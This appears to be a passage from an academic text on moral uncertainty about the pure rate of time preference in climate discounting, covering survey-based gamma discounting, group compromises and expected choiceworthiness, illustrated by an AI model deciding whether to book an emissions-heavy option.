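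Morgan and Henrion begin their chapter with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's remark that "Probability does not exist." De Finetti meant that probabilities are degrees of belief, not features of the world. If he is right, a probability for future warming and a probability for δ are both degrees of belief, and treating them differently requires another reason. The obvious reason is that observation can correct only the probability for warming.

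Publishing every result lets readers who have a view about δ find the price that follows from it, which an average would hide. It also shows how precisely a designer needs to know δ. In the two-view example the answer changes at a δ of about 0.7%, so a designer who is sure only that δ is below 0.5% knows that the assistant should refuse. A designer who thinks δ could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5% learns only that the decision depends on where in that range it falls. A government can publish three prices without choosing among them, but an assistant has to book either the plane or the ship.

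### Harman's objection

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that people's moral credences usually make no difference to what they should do. Harman is arguing against a view she calls uncertaintism. On this view, someone who is 90% sure an act is a minor duty and 10% sure it is a grave wrong should hold back, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance.

If moral credences determine what people should do, as uncertaintism claims, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should do what that view requires. People don't deserve blame for doing what they should do, given everything they believe, so uncertaintism implies that being certain of a false moral view is an excuse. Harman disagrees, using the example of Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's finances. Harman says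 that knowing he is killing innocent people is enough to make Max blameworthy.

Harman accepts that credences about facts can affect what someone should do. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She should not shoot, because she might kill someone. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive. After listening to some conservative speeches, he has a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, uncertaintism implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, and most readers will probably agree. On this view, a designer could average over estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide but not over values of δ, and the assistant should use whichever δ is in fact right.

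MacAskill and colleagues reply that certainty alone doesn't excuse anyone. They say Susan deserves no blame because she did her best to examine the facts and the moral arguments before she split the drug. Harman would still blame a version of Max who had thought about morality as much as most people do and taken the opposing arguments seriously. MacAskill and colleagues can answer by separating how well people's choices fit their own moral beliefs from whether those beliefs are true. Max's choices might fit his beliefs well even though those beliefs are terribly wrong. This answer is coherent, but it weakens the "ought" of moral uncertainty, because doing what one ought in this sense no longer settles whether one deserves blame.

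Using epistemic probabilities also helps, since Max's confidence doesn't make his view probable. Harman responds to a similar proposal, on which only justified moral credences count. She argues that if testimony can justify a false moral view, Max may have good grounds for his and still be blameworthy. Most lay people seem to agree with Harman. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, a psychology thesis drawing on several studies, found that lay people did not regard moral ignorance as an excuse.

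However, someone choosing a δ mainly wants guidance, and "use the right one" doesn't help a person who doesn't know which one is right. In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016), Sepielli's central reason for taking moral credences into account is that people need norms they can follow while they are uncertain, and only norms that respond to the uncertainty can meet that need. This seems a good reason to reject Harman's conclusion when designing an objective. Bob's case is still a problem for any rule that lets an implausible view determine the choice because the stakes would be very high if that view were true.

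In the same paper, Sepielli answers Brian Weatherson's objection that people who act on moral credences care about morality in the abstract instead of about what actually matters. An example is someone who thinks that eating meat is probably fine but avoids it in case it is wrong. Sepielli replies that a person with a credence of 0.5 that animal suffering matters can be moved by the suffering itself, though somewhat less strongly than a convinced vegetarian.

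### If there is no moral truth

Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs about a moral truth. On their view, someone who says δ should be zero is expressing an attitude, such as approval of treating all generations alike. The economists Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner take a related position by treating δ as an ethical primitive.

If moral judgements are attitudes such as disapproval, it isn't obvious how they could involve credences. Sepielli's paper explains the philosopher Michael Smith's distinction between a moral judgement's importance and its certitude. One person may be certain that eating meat is moderately wrong, while another is only half sure that it is very wrong. If these judgements are beliefs, how wrong the act is belongs to the content of the belief, and how sure the person is of it is the credence. If they are just disapproval, they seem to have only a strength,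 which might be the same for both people. Disapproval therefore appears to supply only one of the two numbers needed by any rule that multiplies the stakes by a credence.

MacAskill and colleagues think this is a problem for non-cognitivism, because people obviously are morally uncertain. Together with Jonas Olson, Bykvist, one of the book's three authors, has also argued against one attempt to fit degrees of certainty into a non-cognitivist theory. MacAskill and colleagues' reply is fair, since any account of moral judgement has to make sense of someone who is half sure that eating meat is wrong. But a designer who hesitates over δ could be unsure about a truth or simply undecided, and the two might feel the same to the designer. Theisen also found discrepancies between the metaethical assumptions of philosophers who write about moral uncertainty and those of lay people. People who answer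 a survey question about how probable a moral claim is may not be reporting credences about a moral truth.

### Values as states of nature

In standard decision theory, which goes back to Leonard Savage, the result of an action depends on the state of nature, such as whether it rains. The decision-maker assigns probabilities to the states and utilities to the results. One could treat moral uncertainty the same way, by writing states like "the harm is $500 and δ is 0.1%". Two possible harms and two values of δ give four states with a probability of 0.25 each, and a computer can easily average over them. Hope's model does much the same on a larger scale.

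Dietrich and Jabarian, in *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*, argue that it is a mistake to include δ in the state of the world. If an action causes $500 of harm, its consequences are the same whichever δ is right, and only their evaluation changes. A state that includes δ therefore already contains the utility of every consequence, which the theory was supposed to supply separately from the states. Some versions of the theory do let utilities vary with the state, as an umbrella is worth more when it rains, but the paper argues that states containing values don't fit those versions either.

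Dietrich and Jabarian accept that moral views can have probabilities. Their framework has one set of probabilities for the facts and another for which valuation is correct, so their objection doesn't rule out credences in δ. Separating the two does reveal a hidden assumption about moral risk. They show that taking the expected value over moral views, the rule known as maximizing expected choiceworthiness, is neutral towards moral risk even if the decision-maker is certain that the correct moral view, whichever it is, is averse to risk. They conditionally defend an alternative that doesn't override this belief. A modeller who draws δ and the climate's response together has adopted the neutral attitude, perhaps without noticing the choice.

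### Where facts and values mix

These arguments all depend on being able to tell factual uncertainty from moral uncertainty. People seem to separate the two. Theisen found two psychological dimensions that closely follow the philosophers' distinction. The uncertainty in climate models is harder to sort, partly because deciding which possibilities go into a probability distribution takes judgement.

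Dethier's *Methodologies of Uncertainty* examines a dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus about climate catastrophes. Some processes that could greatly amplify warming, such as the release of methane from the sea floor, are poorly understood, and nobody knows how likely they are to destroy civilisation. Nordhaus left such outcomes out of his model for that reason, while Weitzman wanted to include them because their probability might not be negligible. The decision affects the shape of the distribution. A modeller who treats the estimated spread of outcomes as exact may end up with a normal distribution, while one who allows for error in the estimate gets a t distribution, in which extreme outcomes are more likely. Those outcomes can dominate the calculation, as the worst runs did for Anthoff and colleagues.

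According to Dethier, the economists Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in advice to governments. Weitzman appeals to precaution, while Nordhaus appeals to what is practical, since an individual modeller can't account for every uncertainty and governments can revise their policies as they learn more. These are normative reasons, and Dethier argues that similar reasons bear on the discount rate.

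The link is visible in the Ramsey formula. If yearly growth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the formula becomes

r = δ + ημ − ½η²s²

so uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate. If the uncertainty concerns the average growth rate over a whole period, the errors compound, and the last term has to be multiplied by the number of years. Take View B from the two-view example, and suppose that the average growth rate over the century is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.67 percentage points. The discount rate for a harm in 100 years falls from 3% to 1.6%, and the price of the $1,000 harm rises from $50 to $202. That is the price on View A with certain growth, although δ hasn't changed. A decision about how much doubt to admit about growth can thus matter as much as the whole moral disagreement between the two views.

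Allowing for events outside the model can raise or lower the price of future harm, depending on where the modeller puts them in the formula. Mintz-Woo used outside shocks to justify a positive δ, which lowers the price of future harm. Dethier points out that Weitzman used such shocks to argue for a discount rate that falls over time, which raises the price of distant harm. So we can't assess an argument about δ without looking at how the modeller has treated the other uncertainties.

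This undermines a division of labour in which scientists supply the probability distributions and somebody else adds the values afterwards. Facts and values are still distinct, since whether the methane escapes has nothing to do with anyone's ethics. Isaac (2013), in *Model Uncertainty and Policy Choice*, goes further and holds that uncertainty about a model's predictions is necessarily value-laden. Isaac still recommends formal analysis, using models that combine objective features of the world with subjective features of the policy-maker. Building such a model requires some way of telling the two apart.

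### From a credence to a decision

If there is a moral truth about δ, a designer can coherently have a credence of 0.5 in each of two values. But a credence doesn't determine how to act on it, even when it concerns ordinary facts. Sepielli says that humanity should obviously spend $1 million to deflect an asteroid with a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping it out. People who agree about that can still disagree about whether to maximise expected value or be risk-averse.

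A designer with moral credences may also be unsure which rule for combining them is right, then unsure how to handle that doubt, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people run out of doubts after a few levels and can follow the theory at the first level where they have none. A developer who builds a rule into an assistant has in effect stopped at that level, and has to defend the rule separately from the credences it combines.

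## When experts disagree about discounting, is that uncertainty or a conflict of values?

A developer who doesn't trust their own judgement about the discount rate could ask economists for theirs. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, used the answers of 2,160 economists who were asked by email what interest rate, after inflation, people should use to discount the costs and benefits of projects against climate change. The answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4% and a median of 3%. Combining them into a single weight for future harm requires a rule, and the right rule depends on why the economists disagree.

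### Averaging the discount factors

Weitzman averaged the discount factors, the values that each economist's rate gives to a future dollar, rather than following the more obvious rule of averaging the rates and discounting everything at 4%. *Harnessing the uncertainty monster* (Lewandowsky, Freeman and Mann, 2017) illustrates the difference with two rates, 1% and 7%. A sum of $1,000 in 50 years is worth $607 today at 1% and $30 at 7%, an average of $318. At the average rate of 4%, it would be worth only $135. A single rate of 2.3% would give the same $318, and over 100 years the equivalent rate falls to 1.7%.

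The rate falls because the discount factor, e^(−rH) for a rate r and a horizon of H years, is a convex function of r. It drops steeply as r rises from zero, then flattens out. Over one year the curve is almost straight, so averaging the rates gives nearly the same result as averaging the factors. Over a century it bends sharply. Moving from 4% to 7% then removes little value, because little is left, while moving from 4% to 1% adds a lot. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the factors at 1% and 7% is therefore higher than the factor at the average rate, 4%.

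Eventually the 7% expert's figure adds almost nothing to the average, which is then about half of the 1% expert's figure. Halving the present value of something H years away has the same effect as adding (ln 2)/H to the discount rate. That is 0.7 percentage points over 100 years but less than 0.2 over 400, so the effective rate approaches 1% as the horizon grows.

Weitzman called his method gamma discounting because the answers closely fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values. If the distribution has shape α and rate β, the effective rate for a horizon of H years is

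R(H) = (α/H) × ln(1 + H/β)

*Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) estimates α at 2.54 and β at 63.08 from the positive answers. It also gives the schedules for two pairs of experts with the same average rate but different gaps between their rates.

| Years ahead | Experts at 3% and 5% | Experts at 1% and 7% | Weitzman's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.00% |
| 30 | 3.9% | 2.8% | 3.29% |
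| 100 | 3.6% | 1.7% | 2.41% |
| 400 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.27% |

Whether an assistant averages discount rates or discount factors can change what it does. In the two-view example, an action gains the user $110 but causes $1,000 of harm in 100 years. The discount rate is 1.6% on View A and 3% on View B. If the assistant uses the average rate, 2.3%, the harm has a present value of $100, less than the gain, so it goes ahead. If it averages the discount factors instead, the present value is $126, and it refuses.

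### Opinions about justice or forecasts of interest rates

Economists could have understood Weitzman's question in two ways. The words "interest rate" suggest that he wanted a forecast of market returns, but the mention of climate change may have made them think about what they owe to later generations. Freeman and Groom work out what follows from each reading without trying to settle which one the economists adopted.

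If the answers are ethical positions, asking another 2,000 economists would measure the disagreement more precisely but not reduce it. A planner could then reasonably keep the whole spread and use Weitzman's falling schedule, although Freeman and Groom call this contentious. One model that supports using this schedule has the experts trade consumption with each other across time. It yields a simple average of discount factors only if wealth multiplied by δ is the same for every expert, so the most patient experts would have to be the richest. A majority vote would instead select the median answer, which is 3% at every horizon.

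If the answers are forecasts, they are all estimates of one number, the average risk-free interest rate between now and the horizon. One day everybody will know whose forecast was closest. Until then, the experts' errors partly cancel out, and if the experts are unbiased and independent the rate becomes

R(H) = r̄ − ½σ²H/n

where r̄ is the mean answer, σ the standard deviation of the experts' errors and n the number of experts. The last term is what remains of the convexity effect. In Weitzman's survey σ is about 3 percentage points, so with 2,160 independent experts the term lowers the 100-year rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

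Economists read the same papers, so their errors are not independent. The survey gives no way to measure the overlap, so Freeman and Groom try a range of assumptions. The most pessimistic is that the whole sample contains as much information as 12 independent experts. Even then the schedule is fairly flat, with a 400-year rate that is 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting.

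The social cost of carbon is $15.93 per tonne of carbon on the ethical reading, which uses gamma discounting. That is about three times the $5.35 on the forecasting reading with 12 independent experts. A constant 4% discount rate gives $5.71. The difference between the readings is about as large for the cost of dismantling a later generation of British nuclear power stations, which is £13.4 billion on the ethical reading and £4.9 billion on the forecasting one.

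Many experts' answers presumably reflect both uncertainty and values. An economist with firm ethical views about δ and η still has to forecast growth to use the Ramsey formula. Freeman and Groom point out that even a purely ethical approach tends to exaggerate the decline in the discount rate over time, because part of the spread in answers comes from forecasts that more information would improve.

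Their ethical reading also leaves out that someone who believes in a moral truth about δ can treat the experts' ethical answers as estimates of it. The errors in those estimates should then partly cancel here too. They may not cancel much, since economists who trained on the same models probably share some mistakes, and no one will find out later who was right. But a designer who uses the survey as evidence of a moral truth can't keep its full spread as their own uncertainty without explaining why they learned so little from 2,160 opinions.

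Lewandowsky and colleagues put values and forecasts into one calculation. They combined two values of δ (0, weighted 65%, and 3.15%, weighted 35%), two values of η (0.5 and 2.2), and 48 projections of economic growth, which gave 192 discount rates. The projections differ in how uncertain the climate's response is, how much the world emits, and how the world economy develops. Averaging the corresponding discount factors gave a rate of just under 2% for harm in 2100.

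To justify this, Lewandowsky and colleagues treat each growth scenario as the opinion of a hypothetical expert, so differences between factual scenarios also count as irreducible disagreement. This is hard to accept, because by 2100 everyone will know how much the economy grew. A planner may still average discount factors over possible futures, but that requires a probability for each future, and giving each scenario a separate vote doesn't provide one. Future emissions also depend partly on the climate policies that the discount rate is supposed to guide.

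Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that the discount rate falls below 2% by the end of the century irrespective of one's ethical stance. But average growth to 2100 is positive in all their projections, so anyone who accepts a rate of pure time preference (δ) of 3.15% must have an average discount rate above 3.15%. The 2% figure comes from pooling that person's view with views that person rejects.

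### A compromise between people with different rates

Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, treat disagreement about δ as a conflict of values. They argue that reasonable people can disagree about δ, as they can about the death penalty, and that no answer is objectively correct. The economist's job is then to represent people's views. Heal and Millner find a rate for the whole group by asking how its members would share consumption efficiently.

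Imagine a planner who divides each year's total consumption, C(t), among people who have the same η but different values of δ. Person i has a weight w_i, and the planner maximises the weighted sum of everyone's discounted welfare. The best division is one where moving a dollar between any two people would no longer raise the sum, which means that

w_i × e^(−δ_i t) × c_i^(−η)

is the same for everyone. Each person's share of consumption is therefore proportional to y_i(t) = (w_i e^(−δ_i t))^(1/η). Impatient people get more early on, and patient people get more later.

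Putting these shares back into the sum shows that the group values total consumption like a single person would, with a discount factor proportional to [Σ y_i(t)]^η. The yearly rate at which this factor falls is

δ*(t) = Σ δ_i y_i(t) / Σ y_i(t)

The group's discount rate is a weighted average of its members' rates. The weights shift towards the more patient members over time, so the group's rate keeps falling and approaches the lowest rate any member holds.

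In the two-view example, η is 1 and the two views start with equal weight, so the group's δ starts at 0.8%, halfway between 0.1% and 1.5%. By year 100 the discount factors are 0.905 on View A and 0.223 on View B, so View A has about 80% of the weight and the group's δ has fallen to 0.38%. Its average over the century is 0.57%. Adding 1.5% for growth gives a total rate of 2.07% and a price of $126, at which the assistant refuses.

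This is the same $126 that came from averaging the discount factors. When η is 1, the two methods always give the same result, although Heal and Millner's method doesn't assume that anyone is uncertain. They also applied it to the social cost of carbon, giving equal weight to Stern's δ of 0.1% and Nordhaus's 1.5% in the DICE model. At every η from 1 to 3, the compromise price was between the prices from the two economists' rates.

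The derivation is a somewhat strange way to settle a moral dispute. It rewards patient people by letting them consume more later. In the example, supporters of View A would receive 80% of all consumption in year 100, but today's supporters will be dead by then, and their descendants may hold other views. The dispute is about what present people owe to later ones, so it is unclear who gains from the exchange. The formula may still be a fair compromise, but its efficiency is a weaker reason to adopt it than it first appears. The formula also weights each view by the share of the present population that holds it, so the people who will suffer the harm have no say.

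### Plans that the group later abandons

A further problem with a falling rate is that the group's decision can reverse over time, even if nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind about δ. Suppose that in year 100 an assistant could gain its user $150 by causing $1,000 of harm in year 200. Today's group values that harm at $172 in the money of year 100, so it wants the assistant to refuse. But if the group in year 100 starts again with equal weights, it values the harm at $126, as today's group would value the same harm 100 years from now, so it tells the assistant to go ahead.

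*Collective dynamic choice* (2015) proves that this problem is general: if people's time preferences differ at all, every efficient way of combining them is time-inconsistent unless one person dictates the result. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) replies that such claims treat two properties as one. A group is time-consistent if the plan it considers best today is still best when it reconsiders later. It is time-invariant if it applies the same preferences whatever the date. A group can be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance. In the example, the group in year 100 would keep measuring time from the original date and so start with weights of 80% and 20%.

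Millner and Heal argue that time-invariant group preferences are often the more problematic choice. But giving up invariance also has drawbacks. View A's weight would rise from 50% to 80% without any new argument in its favour, and two assistants whose clocks started 50 years apart would value the same harm differently. A developer may prefer to restart the clock at every decision. Restarting it causes few problems for booking freight, because nobody can take back the emissions afterwards. It matters more for a plan that needs continuing effort, such as planting a forest now and paying to protect it for a century.

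### Planners who may change their minds

Jaakkola and Millner (2022), in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, keep the rival views separate but make their holders less rigid. They imagine a planner who has sole charge of climate policy, holds one view about δ and η, and admits that they may hold another next year. The planner values a plan by the rule

V_i(now) = U_i(now) + b_i × Σ w_ij V_j(next period)

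where U_i is present welfare as view i measures it, b_i is view i's discount factor for one period, and w_ij is the probability of moving from view i to view j. The planner thus gives some weight to judgements that they don't currently share. If all the planner's possible later selves prefer one plan to another, the planner prefers it now as well, so these preferences are time-consistent.

The views come from *Discounting disentangled*, a survey of economists by Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018). Jaakkola and Millner grouped 173 pairs of δ and η into ten clusters and ran a version of DICE with a different planner in charge each time. When the planners were sure they would never change their minds, their carbon prices ranged from $3 to $459 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With a 2.5% chance each year of changing their minds, or an average of once in 40 years, the range narrowed to $27–$126.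 With a 10% chance, it was $46–$96.

The prices converge because each planner's present view mainly affects how they judge the near future. A century from now, any of them will probably have changed views at least once, so they all judge distant damage by a similar mixture of views. But two planners whose different parameters happen to give the same price may arrive at different prices once each takes the other's view into account.

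Applying the same rule to the two-view example, with a 2.5% yearly chance of switching to the other view, lowers View A's price from $202 to $123 and raises View B's from $50 to $93. The ratio falls from about 4 to 1.3. But the narrower disagreement still affects the decision, because the user's gain of $110 lies between the two prices. The assistant should still refuse under View A and go ahead under View B.

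Some of the convergence is built into the method, since every planner expects to draw their future views from the same pool of economists. A planner who is confident that δ should be near zero could object that a later self with a δ of 7.5%, one of the ten clusters, would be mistaken. The doctor's future self would have reflected for longer, whereas planners' views in the model change at random.

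In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) review ways of combining views about discounting and find that the promising ones all imply that risk-free discount rates for the distant future should be very low. How low depends on the method. In the two-view example, the group that shares consumption ends up with a δ of 0.1%, the lower of the two original values. The planners who may switch views both end up at about 0.7%.

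### The 2% rate

Weitzman asked for a single rate, so nobody can tell how much of the spread came from ethics. Drupp and colleagues asked about the parts separately. They contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting, and 185 gave figures. The most common δ was zero, but the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest 8%. Only 38% chose a value between zero and 0.1%. These answers don't support the broad consensus for a δ at or near zero that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported.

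There was more agreement about the overall discount rate. The median recommendation was 2%, and 77% of the economists said they would be comfortable with it. Almost all of them (92%) would accept at least one rate between 1% and 3%. Fewer would accept Stern's 1.4% (58%) or the 4.5% that Nordhaus used for the long term (31%). Drupp and colleagues note that there is no accepted method for combining conflicting opinions about discounting, and suggest 2% largely because so many experts find it acceptable.

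Many of the economists did not get their recommended rate from the Ramsey formula. When Drupp and colleagues put each person's own δ, η and growth forecast into it, the median result was 3%, one percentage point above the median recommendation, and the two figures matched for only 36 people. Respondents' comments explain some of the gap. Many wanted a lower rate because growth is uncertain or because nature will become scarcer, while others looked to the return on alternative investments. In the two-view example, the assistant refuses at 2%, where the harm is priced at $135, but goes ahead at 3%, where it is priced at $50. Two developers using the same survey could therefore build assistants that act differently, if one copies the experts' recommended rate and the other copies their parameters.

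Economists also disagreed about what kind of question they were answering. On average, they wanted governments to put 62% of the weight on justice towards future generations and 38% on forecasts of financial returns. 80% thought both were relevant. An economist who put all the weight on returns would typically recommend a discount rate about two percentage points higher than one who put it all on justice.

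For *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers. Of the 46 they identified with relevant publications, 29 took part and only 15 gave any figures, so the results need caution. The philosophers' median discount rate was 2.4%, and their mean of 2.27% was the same as the economists' mean. All but one of those who gave a range could accept 2%.

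The philosophers' median δ was much lower than the economists', at 0.075%, and their median η was higher, at 1.25 rather than 1. These differences almost cancel out in an updated version of DICE, where the philosophers' medians give a 2020 carbon price of $219 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the economists' give $227.

No philosopher in the survey held that pair of values. Nesje and colleagues also ran the model separately for each of the ten philosophers who gave both numbers, and the median price from those runs was $112, roughly half the price from running the model once on the median inputs. Three of the ten chose a δ of zero and an η of 2.

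The cancelling also depends on economic growth. With the median parameters, the two groups have the same discount rate when growth is 1.7% a year, which happens to be the economists' average forecast. If the economy stopped growing, $1,000 of harm in a century would be valued today at $928 on the philosophers' parameters and $607 on the economists'. If a victim has a tenth of the user's income, the equity weight is about 18 at the philosophers' η and 10 at the economists'. The difference in η could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. Even so, an assistant that took only the shared rate from these surveys could not work out how much more a poor stranger's loss should count than a rich one's.

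The philosophers' written comments differ even more than their numbers. One rejected pure time discounting because time has no moral significance in itself, while another thought that people may, and sometimes must, give more weight to those closer to them. Several objected to the discounted-utilitarian framework itself, and some preferred to start from the rights of future people. Economists more often suggested technical additions to the formula.

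One philosopher proposed an η of zero for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for all other effects. Presumably this is because people who wrong others owe them just as much when the victims are richer. With View A's δ and growth of 1.5%, the $1,000 harm would be priced at $905 if it is wrongful and $95 if it isn't. On this view, a developer would first have to decide whether an assistant wrongs anyone by booking the plane, and surveys of discount rates don't cover that question.

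## What does maximizing expected choiceworthiness recommend?

A designer with credences in several values of δ can average over them, just as a modeller averages over estimates of warming. The general rule for this is maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours it, on that view's own scale. MEC multiplies each view's figure by the credence in that view, adds up the results, and selects the option with the highest total:

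EC(A) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in view Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that view. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on machine ethics, applies the formula to a robot choosing between two rooms. A utilitarian view assigns the left room a choiceworthiness of 1 and the right room 0, while a rule-based view assigns them 0 and 3. The left room's total is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right room's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot chooses the right room. The robot's credences differ between the rooms, whereas MEC normally uses one set of credences for every option.

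In the two-view example, the user gains $110, and the harm to others is valued at $202 today on View A and $50 on View B. With a credence of 0.5 in each view, the options compare as follows in present dollars.

| Option | View A | View B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | −$92 | +$60 | −$16 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The average price of the harm is $126, so the assistant refuses. This figure depends on measuring both views in present dollars. The assistant would refuse at any credence in View A above about 40%. A designer who is 55% confident in View B thinks the action is probably fine, but the average price is still $118, so the assistant would still refuse.

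When the facts are also uncertain, the designer first calculates the expected price on each view and then averages over the views. If the harm is equally likely to be $500 or $1,500, the expected prices are again $202 and $50. The order of these steps makes no difference here because both prices are proportional to the harm, but it does when views treat risk differently. Suppose the whole loss falls on someone who lives on $2,000 a year. The gamble is then as bad as a certain loss of $1,134 on a view with η = 1, but $1,250 on a view with η = 2. No single figure for the harm suits both views, so the designer has to calculate the expectation separately for each.

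### The case for averaging

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend the rule partly by criticizing its rivals. The simplest rival is to follow whichever view seems most likely to be right, but its recommendation depends on how finely one divides the views. Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.31 in a δ of 0.1%, and 0.23 in each of 1.4%, 1.5% and 1.6%. The most credible single value is 0.1%, so under this rival rule the assistant would refuse, although the designer is 69% sure that it should go ahead. Under MEC the price is $97 and the assistant goes ahead.

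Another rival is to choose the option most likely to be right. This avoids the problem of how to divide the views but ignores how much is at stake on each. It can also go wrong over a series of choices. MacAskill and Ord's character Ursula has roughly equal credence in three theories. She swaps option A for B, B for C, and C for A′, each time because two of the three theories favour the swap. Yet all three rank A′ below A. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* finds a similar problem in a family of rules that avoid comparing stakes across theories. These rules can prescribe a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the agent finds at all credible. This indirectly supports MEC, but it doesn't show that the comparisons MEC needs are possible.

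MacAskill and Ord also argue by analogy with factual uncertainty. Someone who hasn't worked out whether the 1,000th digit of π is a 7 should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is, even though the answer is a necessary truth, as moral truths may be. People also may not know whether their doubt is moral or factual, like the diner who was unsure about ordering lobster. A designer who copies a δ of 0.1% from a published model could easily have the same problem, since the figure may stand for extinction risk or for time preference. It would be strange if the right way to use the number depended entirely on finding out which it was.

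The analogy supports MEC only as far as maximizing expected value is right under factual uncertainty. MacAskill and Ord accept this and would adopt a risk-averse version of MEC if risk aversion turned out to be right there. But one defence of ignoring risk doesn't carry over to moral uncertainty. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, points out that a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people looks reckless next to a certainty of saving 400, but if 100 officials independently face that choice, the chance that the gambles save fewer people overall is under 3%. Zhao applies this argument only to factual uncertainty. An assistant that books a million shipments will overestimate some harms and underestimate others, and these errors tend to cancel out, whereas using the wrong δ would skew every booking in the same direction.

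### Distant harm and small credences

If the harm is 400 years away instead of 100, future welfare has a weight of 0.67 when the rate of pure time preference (δ) is 0.1%, but 0.0025 when it is 1.5%. The table shows the results for a designer who is 99% confident in the higher rate.

| Years ahead | Weight at δ = 0.1% | Weight at δ = 1.5% | Share of the expected weight due to the 1% credence in 0.1% |
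|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 4% |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.050 | 14% |
| 300 | 0.74 | 0.011 | 40% |
| 400 | 0.67 | 0.0025 | 73% |

Discounting for growth shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the shares are the same in dollars. Take an action that gains the user $15 and costs people $1 million in 400 years. The harm is worth about $1,660 today on View A and $6 on View B. With 1% credence in View A, the average harm is about $23, which is more than the $15 gain, so the assistant refuses even though its designer is 99% sure the action is fine. This happens because discount factors are convex in the discount rate, which is also why Weitzman's rate fell over time.

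Arguments for a positive δ therefore have to be extremely convincing to make much difference. *Climate Ethics* (2017) argues that philosophers' standard arguments against time preference are much weaker than people suppose. A designer who is persuaded by this may become far more confident in a rate of 1.5%. But the lower rate still supplies most of the expected weight on harms 400 years away unless the designer's credence in it falls below about 0.4%.

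The influence of a δ of 0.1% seems tolerable, because the view is respectable and its influence has a ceiling. If δ can't be negative, future welfare never has a weight above 1, so 1% credence in a low rate can add at most 1% of the harm's value before discounting for time preference. The other parameter, η, has no such ceiling. If a victim has a tenth of the user's income, the equity weight is 10 at η = 1 and 1,000 at η = 3. A designer with 99% credence in η = 1 and 1% in η = 3 gets an average weight of 19.9, nearly double the weight they think is almost certainly correct.

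### Could the rate be negative?

Most of the debate about δ is over whether it should be zero or positive. Price (2024), in *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations*, argues that negative values should also be considered. Suppose one stranger attacks another, both end up in equal pain, and a bystander has one dose of painkiller. It seems better to give it to the victim, which suggests that the welfare of more deserving people counts for more. Price then argues that moral attitudes have improved over the long run, as with the abolition of slavery, and will probably continue to improve. If later people are more disposed to act well, and so more deserving, there is a reason to give their welfare more weight than ours.

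Both steps are open to doubt. Perhaps nobody deserves anything, because people don't control what shapes their characters. Price replies that under MEC the argument needs only an appreciable credence in desert, plus the belief that later people are more likely to be better than worse. Price therefore claims only to have found one reason among several. The designer has to weigh it against others, such as a reason to favour people who are worse off, which would count against later generations if they will be richer.

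Price doesn't propose a figure, so this example uses −0.5%. The discount rate in the two-view example is then 1%, and the $1,000 harm is worth $368 today. If the designer gives this view 10% credence, taken equally from Views A and B, the average price rises from $126 to $150. Over 1,000 years, a constant rate of −0.5% would multiply the weight of future welfare by 148, and even a small credence in it would outweigh all the other views. Price's argument hardly supports that, because people 1,000 years from now are unlikely to be 148 times as deserving. A small extra weight that levels off would fit the argument better. Still, a designer whose distribution for δ stops at zero gives every negative value zero credence, and should have a reason for doing so.

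### An argument for strong climate action

If small credences can dominate a decision, moral uncertainty might by itself justify strong action on climate change. *Moral Uncertainty and Climate Change* develops this argument from a remark by Weitzman. Its empirical claim is that the chance of warming extreme enough to destroy civilisation, or ruin its long-run prospects, is above about 1%. Its moral claim is that this would be so bad that it outweighs all lesser damage many times over. Governments don't have to accept either claim for the argument to work, as long as they give both some credence, as seems reasonable when serious experts hold them, and follow a rule like MEC.

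The paper compares carbon prices of $100 and $20 a tonne. It puts the chance of such a catastrophe at about 3%, and supposes that the high price would eliminate that chance while the low price would reduce it to 2.5%. On total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, the value of the difference depends on how many people could live in the future. If the number is a trillion, the high price saves 25 billion lives in expectation, and a government with only 1% credence in total utilitarianism still has to count that as 250 million. The paper cites a result by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord that, with some qualifications, total utilitarianism dominates the average if the possible population is large enough, however small the credence in it. Showing that the two claims are probably false therefore does not refute the argument.

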